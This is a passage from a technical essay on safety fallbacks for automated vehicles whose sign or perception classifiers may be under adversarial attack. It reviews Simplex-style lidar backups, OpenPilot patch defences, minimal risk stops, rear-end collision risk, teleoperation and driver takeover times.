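In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) back up Baidu's Apollo with a lidar-based obstacle detector that uses no machine learning. A typical lidar has a vertical stack of lasers. The detector starts with the lowest beam, which it assumes hits the road, and calculates the slope from each measured point to the next one up. The slope is close to zero on a flat road but rises sharply at the back of a car. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the detector treats the point as part of an obstacle.

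Because this is simple geometry, Bansal and colleagues could derive which obstacles the detector is certain to find. An obstacle at distance *x* must be at least *ax* + *b* high, where *a* and *b* depend on the lidar and its position on the car. They calculated that for the main lidar in Waymo's public driving dataset, this minimum height is below half a metre throughout the sensor's 75-metre range. The obstacle must also reflect laser light and be wide enough for a beam to hit it, about 17 cm at 75 metres. At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle, so detecting very close obstacles requires additional sensors.

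The backup's detector does not label objects, because a car only has to know which parts of the road are occupied to avoid a collision. The backup compares the obstacles it detects with Apollo's list, and it brakes if one is missing from the list and the car could hit it before stopping. It needs no attack detector because it responds the same way whether Apollo missed the obstacle due to a sticker or an ordinary error.

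The guarantee covers stationary obstacles above a chosen height, provided that the car stays below a maximum speed:

*v*max = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*.

Here *a* is the braking rate, *L* is the longest computing delay and *D* is the distance within which the car must be able to stop. In the simulation, *a* was 7.5 m/s², *L* was 0.01 seconds and the obstacle was the back of a car, 0.75 metres high. The resulting speed was 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h, which implies a *D* of about 21 metres. The lidar had a range of 100 metres, but at distances longer than *D* the gaps between its beams are too large to guarantee detection.

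The speed limit depends heavily on the braking rate. If a wet road reduces the braking rate to 4 m/s², the formula gives a limit of about 47 km/h. The computing delay matters less. Bansal and colleagues measured the backup's two steps, and the longest times add up to 0.048 seconds. Using that number lowers the original limit only to about 63 km/h.

Bansal and colleagues first tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset. Of 7,565 labelled road users that posed a collision risk, it passed the automatic check on 7,402. They inspected the other 163 by hand, attributed 153 to inaccurate labels in the dataset and ten to the detector splitting one vehicle into pieces, and concluded that it had not missed any road users. The result is good, but it depends partly on their own judgement, and the scenes contained no rain or fog.

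They then ran 2,400 simulations with a vehicle blocking the road 10 to 100 metres ahead and starting speeds of 5 to 40 m/s. In a third of the runs, they deleted the vehicle from Apollo's output. Below the speed limit, the backup's outcomes matched those of a car that braked immediately. Some collisions were unavoidable, since a car at 15 m/s needs 15 metres to stop and the obstacle was sometimes only 10 metres away. Above the limit, the backup had more collisions than the car that braked immediately.

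Perception Simplex can't replace the sign classifier because lidar can't read signs. If the vehicle misses a stop sign, the backup might brake for a car crossing the junction, but its guarantee excludes obstacles that move into the vehicle's path. The backup can only brake, and its guarantee also doesn't cover traffic lights, lane markings or false obstacles in Apollo's list.

Perception Simplex can also brake too often. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) placed an undetected obstacle in the next lane, close to the car's path. Perception Simplex completed only one of ten simulated routes because it kept stopping for the obstacle. The new version also uses the main system's lane detection. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest. It completed seven of the ten routes without a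 collision, but it assumes the lane detection is correct. An attacker who alters the apparent position of the lane could make a dangerous obstacle appear to be in the next lane.

The new design can also send obstacles the backup detects to the main planner, which can then change the route before the backup brakes. In a separate simulation, the car got past an obstacle in its own lane in 29 of 39 runs. This is more useful than stopping every time, but it requires a main planner trustworthy enough to look for another route and a backup that checks the new plan.

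### Simplex on a physical robot

Nesti and colleagues are more concerned with an intruder in the software. They put the neural network and the safe controller on the same chip but in separate virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. A small program called a hypervisor gives each virtual machine its own processors, memory and connections. Only the neural network's virtual machine can access the internet, and the safe controller's virtual machine controls the motors.

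They tested this on a small wheeled rover in a corridor. The safe side measures the distance to obstacles with lidar. It limits the speed to 1.5 m/s in an outer safety zone and 1 m/s in a closer one, and stops the rover in the closest zone. This graded response is gentler than Perception Simplex's emergency braking. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the system triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack that doubled the speed commands from the network, the limits kept the rover from hitting anything, and it still completed the course.

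This is good evidence for keeping the safe controller separate from the suspect software, and unlike the tests of Perception Simplex, it involved a physical vehicle. However, it provides little evidence about attacks on a sign classifier, because the rover's driving network used lidar distances and its camera only recognised a QR code at the end of the corridor. Nesti and colleagues also made the side safety zones smaller than the front ones, because the corridor was only two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many false stops. A car on a narrow street would have a similar problem.

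### Falling confidence in OpenPilot

Some backups keep using camera images but process them differently. In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021), Jiao, Liang and colleagues developed one for OpenPilot, an open-source level 2 driver assistance system. The attack they addressed was a patch on the road that looked like dirt and could move a car out of its lane within a second.

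OpenPilot's network detects the left and right lane lines and predicts a path. The planner averages the three, giving more weight to those with higher confidence. The patch lowered the network's confidence in the lane lines, so the planner relied more on the predicted path, which the patch had also bent. OpenPilot's way of handling uncertainty therefore made the attack more effective.

Jiao and colleagues used the fall in confidence as an alarm. Once it drops below a threshold, their system makes several changes:

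1. It switches to a second perception network that also estimates how uncertain each point on the lane lines is. This network processes the same image 20 times with different parts randomly switched off. If the results vary a lot, the uncertainty is high.
2. It looks through the outputs of the last seven frames, or 0.35 seconds, and uses the one with the highest confidence.
3. It calculates a new path from the lane lines, giving more weight to the less uncertain line, and blends it with OpenPilot's original path.
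4. It slows the car down and steers more cautiously, using wider margins of error for the lane lines.

In the simulator, OpenPilot alone drifted 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways, enough to leave the lane. The new system drifted 0.1 to 0.4 metres and stayed in its lane. It reduced the drift by 55.34% to 90.76%, depending on where the patch was and how much of it the attacker could alter. In a separate test that used real highway images and a mathematical model of the car's motion, it reduced the drift by about 67%.

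This is only partial isolation, because the suspect path still affects the steering. Jiao and colleagues combine the confidence in the two lines as *c* = *l* + *r* − *lr*, and give the original path a weight of *c*. If the confidence in each line falls to 0.3, *c* is 0.51. If that is low enough to trigger the switch, the suspect path still has about half the weight. The stored frames help mainly against short attacks, but one of the patches was 96 metres long, which takes almost five seconds to cross at the test speed of 20 m/s.

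The results don't cover patches designed to keep confidence high. The earlier examples showed that a network can be confidently wrong, and this system would not switch in that case. The second network also processes the altered image.

Later work on driver assistance found the same underlying problem. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes bright patches within shadows that lane detectors mistake for lane markings. The patches made a real car leave its lane while it was being driven by a Comma 3X, a device that runs OpenPilot. Defences that clean up the image before detection gave only limited protection. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) found that, without additional safety mechanisms, OpenPilot had accidents in all simulations with adversarial patches. In one scenario, where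 the car ahead braked suddenly on a curve, it crashed even without an attack.

### When the backup fails too

A backup helps only if it still works when the main system fails. Suppose each fails in one of every 1,000 dangerous situations. If the failures are independent, both fail in one in a million. But if 10% of the main system's failures have a cause that also disables the backup, both fail in about one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. Engineers call a failure with a shared cause like this a common-cause failure. An attacker can make one more likely by finding and attacking something that both systems depend on.

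Automatic emergency braking follows simple rules, but it can still depend on the perception network. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. Both controllers received their list of objects from a neural network that processed lidar data. The researchers changed this list to imitate the effects of attacks in which someone places specially shaped objects on or near the road.

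When the car ahead disappeared from the list for more than 0.4 seconds, the vehicle crashed in 27.3% of highway runs, compared with none when there was no attack. The controller had discarded what it knew about the car and treated it as a new object when it reappeared, which delayed braking by an average of 0.6 seconds. False obstacles caused emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs, and in most of these cases the obstacle was present for less than 0.3 seconds. The controllers responded to the false information as designed.

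Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before emergency braking reduced false braking by 63.7%. Slowing down when detections became unstable cut the highway collision rate after an obstacle disappeared from the detections from 27.3% to 9.4%, but increased travel time by 6.8%. Ganiuly and colleagues inserted the errors directly into a simulation, so the percentages don't show how often real attacks would succeed. The results do show that a simple controller is a poor backup if it gets its information from the network under attack.

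Perception Simplex avoids this problem by using raw lidar measurements, but this doesn't work if the measurements are false. Bansal and colleagues explicitly exclude lidar spoofing, in which an attacker sends false laser signals to the sensor. An object that absorbs laser light could also defeat the detector. A radar-based check would make it harder to fool both systems with one attack, although radar usually gives a less detailed picture.

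A useful rule in *Synergistic Simplex* bars the backup from using any output that also feeds into the detector it is checking, because an error in that output can affect both. The backup may use a function such as lane detection if neither that function nor the obstacle detector feeds into the other. But the rule doesn't exclude every common cause of failure. Lane detection and obstacle detection can satisfy it while using the same camera, and one bright light could disable both. In the experiment, both outputs also came from the same end-to-end driving model.

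The two systems may also share a computer. An overloaded processor can delay the main network and the backup at once, and an intruder may be able to change both programs. Nesti and colleagues' separation reduces these risks, but the two sides still share a chip and the hypervisor. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory among the shared elements that a safety case for a Simplex design must analyse. A safety case is the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use.

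If the backup is also a neural network, it may have the same weaknesses as the main network if both learned from the same images. Developers can use different data and designs, but they would still have to test how often both networks fail on the same attacked images. A geometric detector has no training data, which is a strong reason to use one where possible.

For many tasks, a system can't isolate the classifier and keep operating on a backup. Ferreira and colleagues point out that simple controllers are hard to build without machine learning, because learned perception is often the only way to get the necessary information. In practice, systems usually hand control to a human or brake hard. A human may not react in time, and braking hard on a highway can cause a crash. For now, a verifiable backup can help a car avoid hitting things, but it would take much more to keep driving through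 a city without the main perception network.

### Reconnecting the classifier

Since most alarms are likely to be false, there will often be good reason to reconnect the classifier. The easiest test is whether the alarm has stopped, but that is weak evidence, because an attack can pause or the detector may be missing one that is still under way. The usual Simplex rule doesn't show that the classifier is right either. It only establishes that the vehicle is back in a state the backup can handle.

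The vehicle could keep running the classifier without using its output, and compare the classifier's labels with the map and the other sensors. If the classifier gets 300 signs in a row right, one can be about 95% confident that its error rate on similar signs is below 1%. A car that passes 30 usable signs an hour would need ten hours to pass that many. Even a perfect record on ordinary signs is little evidence of how the classifier handles altered ones.

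A better test for restoring the classifier is whether the cause has gone. An altered sign affects the vehicle only near that sign, so the vehicle can reasonably start using the classifier again after passing it if the other checks find nothing wrong. After interference with a camera, the vehicle should wait until the image is clear and the camera has agreed with lidar about nearby objects for some time. After a suspected intrusion, the vehicle needs a clean copy of the software, because an intruder could make the classifier give correct labels until the vehicle trusts it again. The hypervisor that Nesti and colleagues use can shut down a compromised virtual machine and restore a trusted copy, but the intruder may get back in unless someone also fixes the weakness.

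A vehicle that reconnects too easily may switch back and forth. In Perception Simplex, the backup stops braking as soon as the main system detects the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues chose this because the main system may have a better response, for example if swerving to avoid a deer would cause a worse crash. But if an attack makes the main system's detection of the obstacle flicker, the brakes could repeatedly go on and off. Ganiuly and colleagues observed this kind of behaviour in 52.4% of runs with flickering detections. Limiting how quickly the braking could change stopped it in 78.5% of the affected runs.

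A common remedy is to make the condition for returning to the main controller stricter than the condition for leaving it. The pendulum's monitor switches to the backup when its instability value reaches 1, but does not switch back until the value is below 0.1. A classifier monitor could similarly require the suspicion score to stay much lower than the level that triggered the switch for several seconds before reconnecting the classifier. Without the wait, a brief drop in the score between two attacked frames would be enough to reconnect it.

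Stricter thresholds don't prevent an attacker from placing several altered signs along a route, each of which triggers a new alarm after the vehicle has recovered from the last. The vehicle could therefore limit automatic reconnections per trip and keep the classifier isolated once it reaches the limit. Nesti and colleagues are stricter and require a human operator to acknowledge a safety stop before the neural network can drive their rover again.

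## Stopping the vehicle, and when stopping is dangerous

A vehicle that keeps its classifier isolated and has no adequate backup must end its trip. It does this through a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state meant to reduce the risk of a crash. According to ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), a standard for these manoeuvres, the vehicle should stop in the safest achievable way rather than as quickly as possible. It may break traffic rules to do so, for example by stopping in a traffic lane.

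The automated driving system performs the minimal risk manoeuvre itself. If a failure leaves the system unable to control the vehicle, a separate function stops the car, which the standard calls a failure mitigation strategy. A car that has isolated only its sign classifier can still perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. If the suspect network handles most of the driving, the separate function may be the only remaining way to stop the car.

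### Why a stopped car may not be safe

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) recounts how, in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car couldn't continue and there was no shoulder, so it stopped in the right lane. Four vehicles drove around it without trouble. After two minutes and 18 seconds, another driver trying to do the same hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in it complained of back pain.

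The Waymo was stable and stopped, but it was hardly safe. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, define a safe state as one in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. They conclude that a minimal risk condition is not automatically a safe state, though they note that standards disagree on this. It may be the best the vehicle can do and still be too dangerous, partly because other road users have to adapt to it.

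The same paper precisely defines several terms that engineers often use loosely. For a combination of faults *f*, the value *o*(*f*) is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still doing its job, 0 if it is in a safe state but has stopped doing its job, and −1 if it is not in a safe state. If the system is still doing its job, its performance determines which of the first two terms in the table applies.

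| Term | *o*(*f*) | Performance | Example with an attacked sign classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | 1 | Normal or better | A second, unaffected classifier reads every sign |
| Fail-degraded | 1 | Below normal | The car drives slowly, using signs stored in its map |
| Fail-safe | 0 | – | The car stops where it poses no unreasonable risk |
| Fail-unsafe | −1 | – | The car stops just beyond a blind bend on a fast road |

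Isolating the classifier and stopping is therefore fail-safe only if the car stops in a suitable place. The terms "fail-safe" and "fail-unsafe" also apply to particular faults, not to a whole vehicle. A car might be fail-safe when a camera breaks but fail-unsafe when an attacker fools its classifier and the remote link fails at the same time.

Stolte and colleagues wrote these definitions mainly for malfunctions, such as a failed steering motor, and assumed that designers had already dealt with the technology's limitations. A fooled classifier has no broken part, so applying the definitions to attacks goes slightly beyond their intended use.

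### Four ways to stop

The stops that need the least perception are usually the most dangerous. The table compares four types of stop for a car that has isolated its sign classifier and for one that has isolated its whole perception network.

| Type of stop | Perception it needs | Without the sign classifier | Without the perception network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking hard in lane | None, though a view behind makes it safer | Possible | Possible |
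| Stopping gently in lane | Lane position and obstacles ahead | Possible | Needs a separate obstacle detector and a stored path or second lane detector |
| Pulling over | Also the road edge, cyclists, pedestrians and traffic in any lane it crosses | Usually possible | Unlikely |
| Driving to a refuge, such as a car park or motorway exit | Nearly everything, including signs and traffic lights | Perhaps, with a good map | Not possible without another complete driving system |

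The best choice also depends on the road. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, consider a stop in a motorway lane especially risky because the surrounding traffic is fast. They suggest that a faulty car should try to limp to the hard shoulder, usually the least risky place to stop. But moving could make things worse if a remote operator loses the connection halfway, the car swerves into a faster lane, or other drivers are confused when a stationary car starts to move. On urban roads, speeds are lower and drivers are more used to stopped cars. Kröger and Brettin base these comparisons on reasoning about scenarios and say that their risk levels are only illustrative.

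Sometimes neither staying put nor moving is acceptable for a car. Kröger and Brettin therefore suggest restricting automated vehicles to places where a minimal risk manoeuvre can end with an acceptable level of risk, even if the vehicles can drive elsewhere. Under that rule, a freeway section without a shoulder might be off limits.

Steering can also prevent a collision that braking cannot. In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026), evasive steering avoided 81% of collisions. The average remaining impact speed was 9.0 km/h, compared with 18.9 km/h for emergency braking alone. However, a car must check that the space beside it is free before it swerves, so it loses this option if it has isolated the only system that can do so.

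A vehicle can stop without current perception if the stop is prepared in advance. *Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver* (Duerr, Ziehn and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that regularly updates the emergency-stop settings of a hydraulic or mechanical system while everything still works. If the electronics fail, the system carries out the latest plan blindly, without needing them.

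Stolte and colleagues describe a less extreme version called Safe Halt. The main driving system keeps supplying an emergency path and a maximum speed for each part of it. If the main system fails, Safe Halt follows that path while an independent detector checks it for obstacles and adjusts the speed.

Both designs suit a sudden breakdown better than an attack. The main perception system helps produce the emergency plan, and an attacker may have been fooling it for several seconds before the alarm. The car could use an older plan from before the first suspicious frame, but at 50 km/h a plan from three seconds ago starts about 42 metres behind the car, so it would have to be long enough to still be useful.

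*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes another approach, in which the vehicle compares the objects that several different perception models detect in a zone around it. It discards inconsistent results and retains basic information about its surroundings, which it can use for restricted driving or a controlled stop. This leaves more options than braking blind, unless the attack has caused the same errors in the models.

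### The car behind

Remote driving provides the best evidence on the dangers of braking in lane, because many remotely driven vehicles brake to a standstill if they lose their connection. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) examines how this would affect the driver behind.

They used drone recordings of traffic on a straight urban road with a 50 km/h limit. They selected pairs of vehicles in which one was clearly following the other, and removed pairs with pedestrians or cyclists close by. Each recorded frame of a pair became a starting point for a simulation, about 186,000 in all. The front vehicle lost its connection and braked immediately, either at 3.41 m/s², a fairly typical rate for a human driver in an emergency, or at half that rate.

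The follower reacted after a delay of up to 2.5 seconds. In one model, it then braked at a constant 3.41 m/s². In the other, the intelligent driver model, it adjusted its braking to the gap, up to the same rate. The table shows the percentage of simulations that ended in a collision.

| Follower's reaction time | Front car brakes at 3.41 m/s²: constant braking | Same: intelligent driver model | Front car brakes at 1.71 m/s²: constant braking | Same: intelligent driver model |
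|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1.0 s | 8.1% | 8.7% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1.5 s | 27.4% | 46.7% | 6.2% | 7.2% |
| 2.0 s | 49.0% | 73.1% | 19.1% | 35.0% |
| 2.5 s | 65.1% | 86.1% | 37.4% | 82.6% |

Brettin and colleagues present the simulation as a check on whether such collisions are plausible, and it shows that they are. The numbers don't predict how often real cars would crash. Consecutive frames of the same two vehicles are very similar, the study covers only one stretch of road, and it doesn't estimate how often connections fail or how often someone is following closely.

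A calculation shows why gentler braking helps. Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, and the second driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 3.41 m/s². The first row uses the braking rate from the simulation of Perception Simplex, the lidar-based backup.

| Front car's braking rate | Its stopping distance | Gap the follower needs |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 m/s² | 13 m | 36 m |
| 3.41 m/s² | 28 m | 21 m |
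| 1.71 m/s² | 56 m | 4 m |

Gentle braking can make the front car much safer from behind, but it requires far more clear road ahead. A car with a trustworthy obstacle detector can use the gentlest rate that still stops it in time. With 60 metres clear at 50 km/h, about 1.6 m/s² is enough. Without a trustworthy detector, the braking rate has to be a guess, and hitting a pedestrian in front would usually be worse than a light collision from behind.

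Researchers at the Technical University of Munich proposed a "free corridor", the path that the vehicle would follow if the connection failed. The remote driver sees this path on screen and has to keep it clear. Brettin and colleagues object that a long corridor may be impossible to keep clear in a city, while a short one again requires hard braking. A pedestrian could also step into the corridor after the connection has failed.

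Brettin and colleagues judge straight-line emergency braking unsafe in the situations they analysed, based on ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that can arise even when a system works as designed. They argue that a developer who specifies hard braking, knowing that connections fail and that people follow closely, has written an inadequate specification. The following driver can't see that the connection has failed, so has no reason to expect a stop. An impact at more than 4–10 km/h counts as potentially harmful, and a lorry behind could do much more damage. Since human drivers rarely brake hard for no visible reason, these crashes would add to those that already happen.

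I find no flaw in the claim that the hazard exists, but the study does not show that another fallback would be safer overall, because it leaves out collisions with anything in front of the vehicle.

 

An automated car that brakes because of an alarm about its classifier has the same problem, since the driver behind can't see the alarm either. Even a gentle stop can surprise people. In Denver in August 2026, a Waymo stopped where there was no stop sign or marked crosswalk. The van behind it stopped in time, but the next car hit the van and pushed it into the Waymo. The van's driver told CBS Colorado that he had seen no reason to stop (*Denver drivers question Waymo behavior after chain-reaction crash*), while Waymo said its car had slowed steadily for a pedestrian waiting to cross. Police cited the third vehicle's driver for following too closely, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo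 involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026).

Rear-end collisions are already the most common kind of serious crash for Waymo. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Half of these happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, so they mostly reflect other drivers' mistakes, but they also show that the driver behind may not react in time.

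Hard braking can also hurt the people inside. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026) summarises reporting that it was the most common cause of injury among people testing automated vehicles.

Waymo's software already takes the traffic behind into account. In March 2026, one of its cars approached a railway crossing in Texas as the lights began to flash. *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing* (BGR, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that the car could not have stopped before the barrier without risking a rear-end collision. The car stopped beyond the barrier, more than 2.5 metres from the tracks. To make this choice, a car needs to perceive the barrier, the tracks and the traffic behind it, and it may be unable to perceive any of them once it has cut off its perception network.

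### When the remote link fails as well

A remote driver could take the car somewhere better to stop, but remote driving can also leave the car with no safe way to stop, as Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*.

Their example is a construction site that an automated car can't handle:

1. The car reaches the site and asks for help.
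2. A remote operator guides it through.
3. The connection fails while the car is still among the cones and workers.

The operator can no longer stop the car. Its automated driving system might be able to, but it was not designed for these conditions, which is why the car needed the operator's help. Brettin and colleagues call this an undefined state because nobody can predict what the car will do.

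They argue that the problem affects most uses of remote operation as a backup. A car within its operational design domain can stop properly by itself but shouldn't need the remote operator, while a car outside it needs the remote operator and may not be able to stop properly without one. A better mobile network makes this happen less often, but whoever runs the vehicle doesn't control the masts or how many people use them.

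Brettin and colleagues would therefore allow teleoperation, their term for both remote driving and remote assistance, only where a dedicated system on the vehicle can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without the connection. In one of their examples, the automated driving system can handle a highway only in dry weather, but the stopping system also works in rain, so a remote operator may drive the car in rain. Neither system can handle snow, so the operator may not drive the car in snow, even with a perfect connection.

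This proposal makes the safety case depend on equipment in the car, which the manufacturer can test, instead of on a mobile network. However, it gives up much of the appeal of remote operation, since an operator could no longer help wherever the automation fails. The stopping system would also be hard to build. Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that it would be a level 4 system, because no driver could take over from it, and they haven't built or tested one. Their proposal also departs from the ISO standard, which treats the manoeuvre as a function of the automated driving system rather than a separate system.

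The argument applies directly to an attacked classifier. The car's designers assumed that it could recognise signs and road users, so isolating the classifier can take the car outside the conditions it can handle, even on a familiar street in good weather. If a remote driver then takes over and the link fails, the car is in the same position as the one at the construction site. An attacker could cause this by interfering with both the classifier and the link.

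Brettin and colleagues propose a rule that would let a remote driver move the car only if the car had a stopping system that did not use the isolated network. A detector like the one in Perception Simplex could provide part of that system, because it finds obstacles ahead without machine learning. The car would also need a way to stay in its lane and, ideally, a rear-facing radar to help it choose how hard to brake.

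### Stops that blocked the road

Even if nothing hits a stopped car, it can get in the way. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected public reports of stops and other failures that caused problems:

- In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets.
- San Francisco's transport agency reported repeated unplanned stops that held up buses, light rail and streetcars.
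- During severe weather in Austin, several cars pulled over as intended but partly blocked traffic, including a ramp.
- In 2026, also in Austin, a robotaxi stopped in the road and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting.

The Austin weather incident is the most relevant to the choice between types of stop. The cars had pulled over, which is usually safer than stopping in lane, but they had stopped in bad places.

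Another case is harder to interpret. A human driver hit a pedestrian, and an automated vehicle then ran over her. Tandon and colleagues write in their list of incidents that the vehicle dragged her, but in their main text they blame the harm on a sudden stop. If the vehicle dragged her, its movement caused at least some of the harm, so the case may be better evidence that a car needs to detect what is underneath it before it moves.

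A stopped car may also need to move again. In San Diego, a Waymo stopped on light rail tracks as the barriers came down around it, according to Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*. Its two passengers got out, and the empty car reversed off the tracks through a barrier. The transit agency is investigating why the car stopped there. A car that had isolated its perception and was waiting for a remote decision might have stayed on the tracks.

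Tandon and colleagues propose that vehicles should choose stopping places that don't block lanes or ramps, recognise emergency scenes and make way for responders, and interpret police officers' gestures and spoken instructions. One experimental system recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds, but under controlled conditions. They also suggest that vehicles could get roadworks information from public data feeds, and that remote staff could give advice or drive.

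Most of these remedies need more perception, so they would help least when the perception network is under attack. Gesture and speech recognition would also give attackers new things to imitate. Stopping places marked on a map in advance are more promising, because a car can look them up without recognising anything. The car would still need to determine its position and check that the place is empty.

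The incidents are a small selection from news reports, hearings and official documents, and Tandon and colleagues note that reporting is inconsistent. The selection doesn't show how often stops go wrong. None of the incidents involved a known attack on a classifier.

### Forcing a car to stop

An attacker may want to stop or delay a car rather than crash it. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) studies attacks that make a car's planner so cautious that the car fails to complete its trip or takes far too long. The paper calls this semantic denial of service. The car's computer still works normally, unlike in an ordinary denial-of-service attack, which overloads it.

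The researchers chose this goal because they expected commercial planners to be as cautious as possible by design. They cite a Waymo that got stuck in the middle of a road, forcing other vehicles to pass it in the oncoming lane. The car's display showed its surroundings correctly, so they suspected the planner, although there was no official explanation. Other Waymos had trouble pulling away from stop signs because human drivers took advantage of their caution. According to Engadget, researchers at the University of California, Irvine have also found that automated vehicles often make dangerous stops for harmless objects at the roadside.

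If the car has perceived everything correctly, isolating the classifier won't help. An attack detector would have nothing to find, and the backup might be even more cautious than the main planner.

Attacks on perception can have the same effect, as when false obstacles set off emergency braking in the simulations by Ganiuly and colleagues.

A rule that stops the car after every alarm makes this even easier. The attacker also chooses where to trigger the alarm, which gives them some influence over where the car stops.

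False alarms alone may make such a rule a bad idea. In the earlier example, a detector gave 0.9 real alarms and 1,000 false ones per million hours of driving. Let *p* be the probability that a stop causes a crash, and *q* the probability that a real attack causes one if the car keeps driving. If stopping always defeats the attack, it reduces the number of crashes only if

1,000.9 × *p* < 0.9 × *q*.

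Even if every real attack would cause a crash (*q* = 1), stopping is worthwhile only if fewer than about one stop in 1,100 causes a crash. If only one attack in ten would cause a crash, the limit is about one stop in 11,000. The calculation treats all crashes as equally serious and uses invented numbers for the detector, but it shows how safe a stop has to be when most alarms are false.

A car can lower this risk by slowing gently first and stopping only if the suspect label would change its plan. It can then continue to a stopping place it has already checked, if its remaining systems can get it there. The drawback is that a car under a real attack would keep moving longer.

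A forced stop also takes up somebody's time. Under the ISO standard, a car that has begun a minimal risk manoeuvre can't return to normal driving automatically, and Kröger and Brettin note that resuming the trip always requires a human.

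## Handing control to a person in the car or at a distance

At level 3, the person who takes control is already in the driving seat but may be reading a book or writing emails. When the vehicle meets something it can't handle, such as roadworks or a failed sensor, it issues a takeover request through a sound, a vibration or a message on a screen. It could issue the same request when it detects that its classifier may be unreliable.

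### How long drivers take

Takeover time usually means the time from the request until the driver starts to steer or brake, though some papers call this the reaction time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, reports an average of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases from the literature. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Four manufacturers reported another 1,143 takeovers, with averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds.

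In the earlier example, a car was 40 metres from a stop sign that somebody had altered. At 50 km/h, it travels 38 metres in the 2.72 seconds an average driver takes to touch the controls, which leaves about two metres before the line. To stop at the line, the driver would have to start braking within about 2 seconds of the request at the emergency rate of 7.5 m/s², or within 0.8 seconds at the more typical 3.41 m/s². These figures assume that the alarm goes off as soon as the sign comes into view.

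*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) analysed 129 studies and found that drivers respond faster when the situation is urgent, when they have already done a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request includes a sound or vibration. They respond more slowly if they are holding a device or looking at something else. Response times also varied more when the average was longer, so whatever slows the typical driver probably slows the slowest drivers even more.

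Two members of that team, Martens and Zhang, later warned in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that some individuals may have taken much longer than the averages, and that the analysis covered how fast people took over, not how well. In an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, cited in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no emergency. A car at 50 km/h travels about 357 metres in 25.7 seconds.

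Those drivers had no reason to hurry, so the longest times don't show how long drivers take in an emergency. But an attack on a sign classifier might not feel like an emergency, because the road ahead looks normal and the driver doesn't know the car has misread a sign.

### Why a hand on the wheel is not enough

In a simulator experiment with 30 people, *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* measured the time drivers took to react separately from the time they then took to regain control. The experiment varied the visibility, the gap to the car in front and how sharply that car changed speed. None of these had a clear effect on reaction time, which averaged 3.12 seconds. The gap and the other car's speed changes did affect how long drivers needed to regain control, so a fast reaction is weak evidence of how soon the car is safe.

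*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* reports one study in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds of warning before taking over, but most safely with seven, and another in which they understood their surroundings best with 16 to 30 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 97 metres in seven seconds and roughly 220 to 420 metres in 16 to 30 seconds. A camera would rarely detect an altered sign that far away.

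Cars on the road today can give far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real vehicles, with no attack under way, in situations beyond the limits of their steering systems. The alerts came an average of 0.56 seconds before lane departure in one vehicle and 0.47 seconds in the other. The patch that fooled OpenPilot could move a car out of its lane within a second, so an alert of this kind would be of little use against it.

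A direct view of the road is a great advantage for a driver in the car, because false camera images can't deceive someone looking through the windscreen. But the driver has to look at the right thing, so a message such as "check the sign ahead" would probably help more than a bare instruction to take over.

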